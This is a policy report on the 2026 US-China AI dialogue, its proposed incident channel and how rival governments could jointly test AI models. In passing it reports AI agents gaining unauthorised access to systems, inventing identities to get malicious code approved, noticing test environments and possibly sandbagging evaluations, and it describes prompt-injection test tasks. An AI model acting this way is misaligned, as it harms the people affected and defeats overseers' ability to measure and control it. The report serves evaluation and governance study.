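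On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They mainly discussed a trade truce due to expire on 10 November, but they also talked about AI.

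Xi's state visit followed on 23–25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not use the term. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

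| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. The difference in names could still cause confusion in a crisis. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and no company has announced one. The White House evidently means all AI, but an official who read the American text in the researchers' sense could conclude that an ordinary model breaking into a bank's computers was not an "SI incident".

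Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. George Chen, a partner at a Washington consultancy, told Ng's newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip export controls.

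### Has the dialogue met, and who would take the call?

The US and Chinese governments have held at least one official exchange on AI in 2026. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the New York trade talks had included the "first dialogue on AI", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This was presumably the first under the trade negotiators, since the governments had already met in Geneva. Both lists of summit results refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had earlier covered the subject in a single sentence.

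It is less clear whether this counts as a meeting of the new dialogue, because the presidents only announced the dialogue several days later. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new body would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that the spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department without naming it.

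It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no session either. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

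Bessent has led the American side so far, and He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report through it, or what the side receiving a warning should do.

These details would matter if, for example, an AI agent that an American company was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. The company would have to notice and tell the US government. An official would then have to decide that the break-in was serious enough to report, and know whom to contact in Beijing. The person who received the warning would have to believe that the break-in was an accident and reach the people investigating it before they retaliated. Public statements do not explain how any of these steps would work. Bessent has said only that either government should be able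 to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

### Why did the official talks restart in 2026?

The unofficial meetings continued throughout the two-year gap in official talks, so they alone cannot explain why it ended when it did. Chinese experts had also asked for official talks before the thaw in May. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for them in January, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. The main change that spring seems to have been in Washington.

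Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model is one likely cause. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, and Anthropic at first gave access only to selected users. On 24 April, an American Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. The official mentioned threats from non-state actors, which fits the worry that criminals might obtain such a model. According to Geopolitechs, this gave Washington a reason to involve China, because Chinese developers were probably less than a year behind. If only American companies restricted their most dangerous models, criminals could soon obtain similar abilities from Chinese models. American companies would also resent having to wait for safety reviews while Chinese competitors caught up.

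Mythos also drew attention in China, where a 13 May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy research centre, cited it as an example of how fast AI was advancing. The essay also warned about loss of control. Mythos could therefore have made both governments more interested in talking, even if their experts had never met.

Trade diplomacy gave the two governments an occasion to discuss AI. The presidents already had reason to meet over tariffs and critical minerals, and their economic officials were in regular contact. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists AI with trade and minerals among the possible agreements in New York. In the Chinese list of September results, AI comes seventh of eight, between drug enforcement and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Governments like to finish a summit with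 several agreements, and a promise to keep talking about AI is easy to make.

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. This explanation overlaps with the American concern about Chinese models catching up, but implies a different motive. Someone who accepts it will suspect that any safety proposal is meant to slow China down.

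AI incidents during the summer may help explain why the governments added a warning channel in September, though they came too late to explain the agreement in May. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a security test and asked real people to approve malicious code. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for stricter regulation. Trump at first dismissed the most extreme fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state media accused Anthropic's chief executive of fearmongering. Within weeks both governments had agreed to the channel, although The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was still reluctant to add new safeguards at home.

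The unofficial talks are more likely to have influenced the content of the September agreement than its timing. Participants in such meetings had proposed a warning system. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre recommended ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and early warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted official channels for discussing AI risks and shared information about safety incidents. All three made their proposals before the governments' decision, which fits the theory that experts supply ready-made proposals.

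But governments have set up emergency lines since the Cuban missile crisis, and officials could easily have thought of one for AI. The agreement also lacks the details that years of expert discussion could have supplied, such as a definition of a reportable incident. It doesn't use a common name for the technology, though both sides had access to the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary. The experts probably helped make the idea familiar, but Mythos and the trade talks did more to make it official policy.

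### What do people with experience expect?

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled two groups about which subjects an official AI dialogue could usefully cover. The first was seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden, and the second was six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work. Kimmel did the research at GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance.

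Each person rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress on the subject, given all the ways such talks can fail. Value meant how much the subject mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two subjects above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, where the governments had already agreed on a statement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which companies and governments everywhere rely on. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

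Kimmel ranked four subjects highest on feasibility and value combined: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Specialists can discuss the first three in technical terms, and neither government wants to see those dangers realised. Kimmel recommends starting there with a working group that shares information that each side loses little by disclosing, and that becomes more ambitious if that goes well.

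The poll is too small to rank the subjects precisely. If one of the seven former officials had rated a subject two points higher, the group's average would have risen by about 0.3 points. If 1 counts as 0 percent and 5 as 100 percent, that is about 7 percentage points, which could easily move a subject across the 50 percent line.

Comparing the groups is also difficult. Suppose that ratings within each group typically differ from the average by about one point, measured as a standard deviation. Even with random samples, the margin of error for the gap between the two averages on one subject would be about

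2.2 × √(1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 1.2 points.

A smaller gap on a five-point scale could be due to chance. The optimists' lead on almost every subject is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same thirteen people rated all twelve subjects and a generally hopeful person will give high marks throughout.

The samples were also not random, since all the former officials came from Kimmel's professional contacts and the other group came from contacts and referrals. No former Chinese officials took part. The list of topics drew on an earlier paper about promising topics for US-China dialogue, so it probably left out many less promising ones.

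Still, the difference in outlook is plausible. Former officials have watched agreements fail for reasons unrelated to their content, while people who give their time to unofficial talks have more reason to think that talking works. The poll results don't show which group forecasts better, but they give Track II participants a reason to check with former negotiators before assuming that a technically sound proposal can survive official talks.

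### Do the two sides mean the same thing by "AI safety"?

Geopolitechs found that Chinese and American participants often focused on different risks. The Chinese mostly raised existing problems, such as registering models with regulators, illegal content, copyright and American chip controls. The Americans talked more about catastrophic misuse and systems that might deceive people or escape control. Kimmel says Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could mean protecting users, but also protecting China's own technology from foreign influence. The two governments could therefore sign a text about "AI safety" and expect different things from it.

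It is more practical for negotiators to discuss particular events than the general term. They don't need the same idea of safety to agree that a model should not give a terrorist instructions for making a virus. The gap may also be narrowing, since China's latest safety framework describes loss of control as something some models have already shown. But the incident channel has no list of such events, so the problem remains where it could do the most harm.

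### Are the Chinese experts free to disagree?

Many Chinese participants in AI dialogues depend on the state, as the Soviet scientists at Pugwash did. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of independent support, but their ties to the state may make the talks more useful for passing messages. Chinese experts still disagree about what to propose. In May 2026, Xiao called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow technical exchanges. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear statement to Russia, Britain and France, and to agree on detailed limits for AI in nuclear command systems. Cai insisted that other countries must have a role in AI governance and that China would not accept rules written by the Americans alone. None of them directly challenged government policy, but their proposals would lead to different negotiations.

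American experts, by contrast, can criticise their government freely but often cannot speak for it. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese observers doubt that an American promise would survive a new Congress or president. The Chinese therefore have little reason to make a real concession to someone who cannot guarantee anything in return.

### Could China use the talks to delay?

Some American critics think Beijing wants long discussions because nothing changes while they continue. Kimmel accepts that either government might want to talk without acting. A dialogue lets leaders add an item to a summit statement and look responsible, and it can postpone binding rules.

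Talks can delay a rival only if it waits for them, but the United States has continued to restrict China's access to AI chips during the talks, and the presidents met in Shenzhen anyway. The United States also didn't give up any binding AI rules it had ready for the sake of the dialogue. A more serious risk is that officials will point to an empty dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the problem. This would be harder if the two sides set dates and published which questions they had settled.

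China has its own reason to limit cooperation with the United States, since working too closely with Washington could weaken its claim to speak for developing countries. Asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global AI governance, its foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Favoring the UN could also give Beijing a respectable excuse to keep difficult questions out of the bilateral talks.

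### Would anyone answer in a crisis?

In February 2023, American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, then tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two countries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. China has also suspended whole dialogues in protest, as it did with military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

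An AI warning might be more likely to be heeded if the accident clearly endangered the country receiving it, because ignoring the message would hurt that country most. In the balloon case, by contrast, China had little to gain from listening to an American explanation. A written warning sent to a staffed technical office would also avoid the political question of whether a minister should be seen taking an American call. But a line that runs through trade officials could be cut off in the next trade dispute, and the September agreement has no provision for keeping it open during one. The militaries agreed separately to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but an agreed channel does little good if one side refuses to use it, as their existing telephone line has shown.

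### What happened to the 2015 cyber pledge?

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. American security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, but the decline had started about a year before the pledge. By 2018 American officials said that China had broken it. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, largely because neither government trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended.

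An agreement to report accidents requires less of a government, which can admit that a model broke into a foreign computer without promising to stop spying or letting inspectors into its laboratories. But intent would still matter if the victim suspected that the "accident" was an attack. To persuade the victim otherwise, the reporting country might have to hand over the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, and a government that uses AI for hacking would be reluctant to set that precedent.

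## Can American and Chinese teams test AI models together without giving away dangerous capabilities?

The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but have not said which incidents count. One difficulty is that neither trusts the other's account of what a model can do. Tests that both sides accepted would help, and both countries have people who could run them. But a good test for a dangerous ability has to include some dangerous information. To find out whether a model can help a terrorist make a virus, testers must write questions about making viruses, and then work out how to get the model's best answers.

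### What is in a test?

Researchers call a structured test of a model an evaluation. It has four main parts, which differ a good deal in what they would teach a rival. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Part | In a test of hacking ability | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 programs with flaws to exploit | How to attack similar programs, or what to train its own model on |
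| Tools and prompts | A command line, and instructions that bring out the model's best work | How to make its own model more capable |
| Scoring | One point for each program the model takes over | Very little |
| Threshold for concern | Delay release if the model scores above 35 percent | Perhaps which attacks the tester's government fears |

Testers seldom get a model's best work just by asking for it, so they reword the instructions, add tools and let the model write more before it answers. They call this elicitation, and without it they may miss an ability the model has. But anyone who learns these techniques can use them to make a model more useful.

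The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. It says that teams comparing models should always score answers the same way. They may need to prompt each model differently, though, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what the model can do. The scoring method is what teams most need to have in common, and sharing it also gives away the least.

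*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists information testers should withhold, including questions and answers about making weapons and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. It also advises withholding a large share of any test set, because developers may train on questions that become public. Testers can instead explain how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps add some made-up examples. ISED would let trusted bodies see more and names the network's members among them, but China is not a member.

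### What allies learned by testing together

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency. CAISI (2026) said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", so even this group is not purely scientific.

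The first joint test was deliberately easy. American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a public set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the model first scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the Americans'. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answers and limited their length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 percent for the British team to 82.7 percent for the Americans, who had put more work into their prompts.

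These were friendly teams using public questions. An American and a Chinese team with the same gap might each suspect the other of hiding something. The gap would also be harder to resolve if the test concerned weapons, because the teams would need to compare answers that could themselves be dangerous.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The network's third exercise, its largest, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Every member except the United States took part, and the teams that tested hacking used code from CAISI.

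One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private data. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page that the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The larger model handled 33 to 57 percent of tasks safely, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14 to 35 percent.

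Two other models graded the results, and people then graded them separately. The AI graders disagreed with the people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were too strict.

Canada's team noticed that both models seemed to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A team without Farsi speakers could easily have reported the result as good news. American and Chinese testers could help each other avoid the same mistake in English and Mandarin without discussing weapons.

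In the other half of the exercise, two open-weight models attempted 119 hacking puzzles. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the amount of text the models could use produced almost no extra successes. The puzzles had faults. The instructions for one named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around such faults, but a rival government could mistake a broken test for a weak model.

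### Testing Chinese models without Chinese help

CAISI can test downloadable Chinese models without China's permission. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for evaluations of foreign systems. CAISI's first such report, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests, and the American models did better in nearly every category, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

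The most revealing of these reports covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it was about eight months behind. The choice of questions explains much of the difference. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

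That pattern could mean that DeepSeek trained on public questions, or that it reported the tests where its model did best. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model about as capable overall as an American one released six months earlier. In hacking, the gap was only four months.

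CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their results four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on only 41 tasks.

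These reports give the US government much of what it would want from a joint test, and CAISI can keep its best questions private. But they contain little information about Chinese companies' unreleased models or how those companies test their own models.

Beijing does not appear to have published a technical reply to any of them, but it has reasons to distrust them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article proposing an American policy on Chinese models, treats testing and restrictions as parts of the same programme. CAISI also measures political censorship, and found Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, highly censored in Chinese but fairly open in English, Spanish and Arabic. That finding is useful, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept it as a neutral one about safety. Even Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which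 considers CAISI indispensable to any serious talks, calls American assessments of Chinese models "sometimes politicized".

Access is also unequal, because Americans can download most of China's best models but the best American ones are closed. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, but Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology.

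### Have the two countries ever tested a model together?

There is no public record of a joint test between American and Chinese government bodies. China Focus describes meetings on related topics, but none included a test. Eighty-eight researchers from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus of 2025, which set priorities for safety research. In March 2026, scholars from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Fudan University compared how their countries regulate the most capable models.

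University researchers have probably tested models together many times. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Most American papers, however, have no foreign authors.

Teams can also use each other's published tests without meeting. China had not joined the network's third exercise, but the Western governments taking part drew about a fifth of its fraud and leakage tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, which researchers at China's Tsinghua University had put online.

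The closest thing to a comparison between American and Chinese evaluators happened by accident, when CAISI and Concordia AI each tested a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested different versions on different tasks, so the scores cannot show whether American and Chinese testers would agree.

### Which safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues wrote the fullest analysis of this question. They ask whether a joint project would advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then apply these four criteria to four kinds of work:

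| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about chips and security; one side builds in a way to cheat | Easier to share |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the rules to suit its own companies | Easier to share |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | The rival uses them to build stronger models | Harder to share |
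| Evaluation | Joint tests of models | The rival learns elicitation methods or sensitive facts | Harder to share |

This ranking is informed opinion. None of the paper's many authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might worry about different things. The paper also leaves out the benefits of each kind of work, so work that is harder to share could still be more worthwhile.

The four areas are also very broad. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, which counts as verification, is surely riskier than comparing scores on school mathematics, which counts as evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues recognise this, and see little danger in writing question sets together or sharing general testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They worry much more about elicitation, the methods testers use to get the best performance from a model. Testers once raised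 models' scores by telling them to "think step by step", and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. It therefore makes more sense to decide separately whether to share each part of a test than to accept or reject evaluation as a whole.

Even allies have not agreed on what to share with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argued that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information from the rest of their own network. A year later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what to share as an open question. Sheehan suggests that if technical details prove too risky to share, the United States and China can discuss their general approach to testing instead.

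### Four ways to test together

American and Chinese teams could cooperate in at least four ways, from the least revealing to the most:

| Design | What each side gives away | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods | Scoring rules, report formats, ways of checking AI graders | That the other side understands the problem |
| Run matched tests at home | A set of harmless tasks | That both teams measure alike, if they test the same model |
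| Use a neutral host | Sealed tasks or a model, to the host only | How that model scores on those tasks |
| Give access to unreleased models | Future abilities and weaknesses | What a model can do before the public gets it |

Exchanging methods doesn't prove anything about a particular model. But Sheehan points out that conversation often makes it obvious whether people have thought seriously about a risk and worked on the safeguards. The experts could start with report formats and statistics. Sharing practical testing skills would probably take longer, since Ding found in a study of nuclear locks that experts share complex know-how only when they already trust each other.

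For matched tests, the two teams would agree on harmless tasks, such as checking whether an agent leaks a password or obeys an instruction to shut down. Both would first test the same open-weight model to calibrate their methods. If their scores agreed, each team could then test its own country's models at home and publish the results. The Americans could check Chinese results by downloading the models. The Chinese could do the same only for open-weight American models and would have to trust the Americans' results for closed ones.

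A neutral host could reduce that problem. One side would give the host sealed tasks, the other would supply a model, and the host would publish only the score and its margin of error. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it ran the fraud and leakage tests in the network's third exercise and has brought American and Chinese researchers together. But Beijing might object that Singapore belongs to a network that excludes China.

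Deciding whose computers to use is harder. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can read the secret tasks. If it runs on the host's machines, the host holds a copy of a model that may have cost billions of dollars to build and that intelligence services would like to steal.

*Position* (2025), a paper on outside testing, argues that both the tester and the model's owner need protection, and that current methods are especially poor at protecting the tester. Software that lets one party compute on another's data without seeing it might eventually help. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such tools. Even with this software, the host could not tell whether the developer had supplied the model it sells.

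Testing unreleased models would provide the strongest evidence. The American and British AI safety institutes have done this together, including with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. If American and Chinese teams did the same, the testers would learn about the other country's upcoming models and how to defeat their safeguards, and the developer would learn from the testers' questions what their government feared. American law might also forbid such tests. According to Asia Society, a 2026 order under export control law barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because of worries that adversaries would bypass its safeguards.

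The two countries could start matched tests on an open-weight model almost immediately. The results would not provide information about the most dangerous unreleased systems, but officials would at least find out whether a score of 30 percent means the same thing when American and Chinese teams report it.

### When do two scores really differ?

Suppose an American and a Chinese team each draw 200 tasks at random from the same large pool and give them to the same model. The Americans report that it completed 30 percent of their tasks, and the Chinese report 38 percent. Someone in Washington suspects the Chinese team of exaggerating.

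Part of the gap comes from the luck of the draw, since one team may have picked easier tasks. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such luck, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 8-point gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. If the teams measured in exactly the same way, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not enough to accuse anyone. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points and the same gap would be about 3.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 5,000 comparisons.

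The teams could also get a clearer answer from 200 tasks if both used the same ones. Suppose the model completed 20 tasks only for the Chinese team and 4 only for the American team, and had the same result for both on the other 176. The gap would still be 8 points but would now be about 3.4 standard errors, because neither team could have drawn an easier set. However, both teams would see every task, whereas a neutral body could give them separate draws and keep the rest of the pool secret.

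A large gap between the teams' scores shows that something differs between them but doesn't identify the cause, which could be dishonesty or just a limit on the length of answers, as in the network's first exercise. More tasks will not remove this kind of error. If one team's AI grader is too generous, its score will still be too high after 1,000 tasks, but it will look more precise.

Statistical uncertainty matters most when a score is near a threshold. Suppose the two governments had agreed that any score above 35 percent was cause for concern. With 200 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is between 6 and 7 points, so the American range would run from about 24 to 36 percent and the Chinese range from about 31 to 45. Both ranges include 35, so neither team could be confident whether the model was above or below the threshold. The governments would need to decide in advance how to handle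 an unclear result, because afterwards each would be tempted to choose the score it preferred.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Two teams can get nearly the same result and both be wrong. Suppose a model can complete 38 percent of the hacking tasks, but it recognises a quarter of them as tests and fails those on purpose. Both teams would then measure about 28.5 percent, and each would take the other's result as confirmation.

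The network's testers saw a different version of this problem. One agent agreed to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number in that name, then described the task as an exercise and warned people to use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. Testers can't correct for this by adjusting every score in the same direction, because a model may behave worse than usual if it treats the task as unreal, or better than usual if it responds to signs of being watched.

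More realistic tasks help catch this behaviour, as does reading the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. With an open-weight model, researchers can also retrain it to try its hardest, or look inside it for signs that it recognises the test. But each test the two countries share gives developers another chance to learn what tests look like. To catch it, teams should therefore keep some of their tests private, even if they share everything else.

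### Who would run the tests?

The official dialogue has a leader on the American side, but the people who understand the tests mostly work elsewhere. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries:

| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks; the National Security Agency for hacking | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other institutes |
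| Decide whether a company may release a model | Nobody, in general | The internet regulator, for public services |
| Lead talks with the other country | The Treasury | The foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI is the natural American partner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations temporarily. It published two on Chinese models in July, so the pause either was short or did not cover them.

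That June, an executive order created a classified test of hacking ability, led by the national security agencies. Developers can give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The test is secret because its thresholds could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do, so American officials could hardly share it with China. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers since 2024, also in secret. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks might nevertheless be among the easier subjects for technical exchange, because neither country wants such weapons to spread. That may be true of general methods, but each country would have to keep its test questions secret.

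China's equivalent of CAISI is harder to identify. The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models, though several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make exchanges with Americans harder. The internet regulator has power over companies, which must register public chatbots with it and pass a security assessment, but it focuses much of its attention on political content. The foreign ministry can negotiate but has no testers of its own.

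Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has already tested foreign models against its own thresholds, would probably be the easiest partner for CAISI. The two could run a matched test without either government reorganising first, if someone senior on each side allowed it. But if the results were alarming, neither could order a company to hold back its model.
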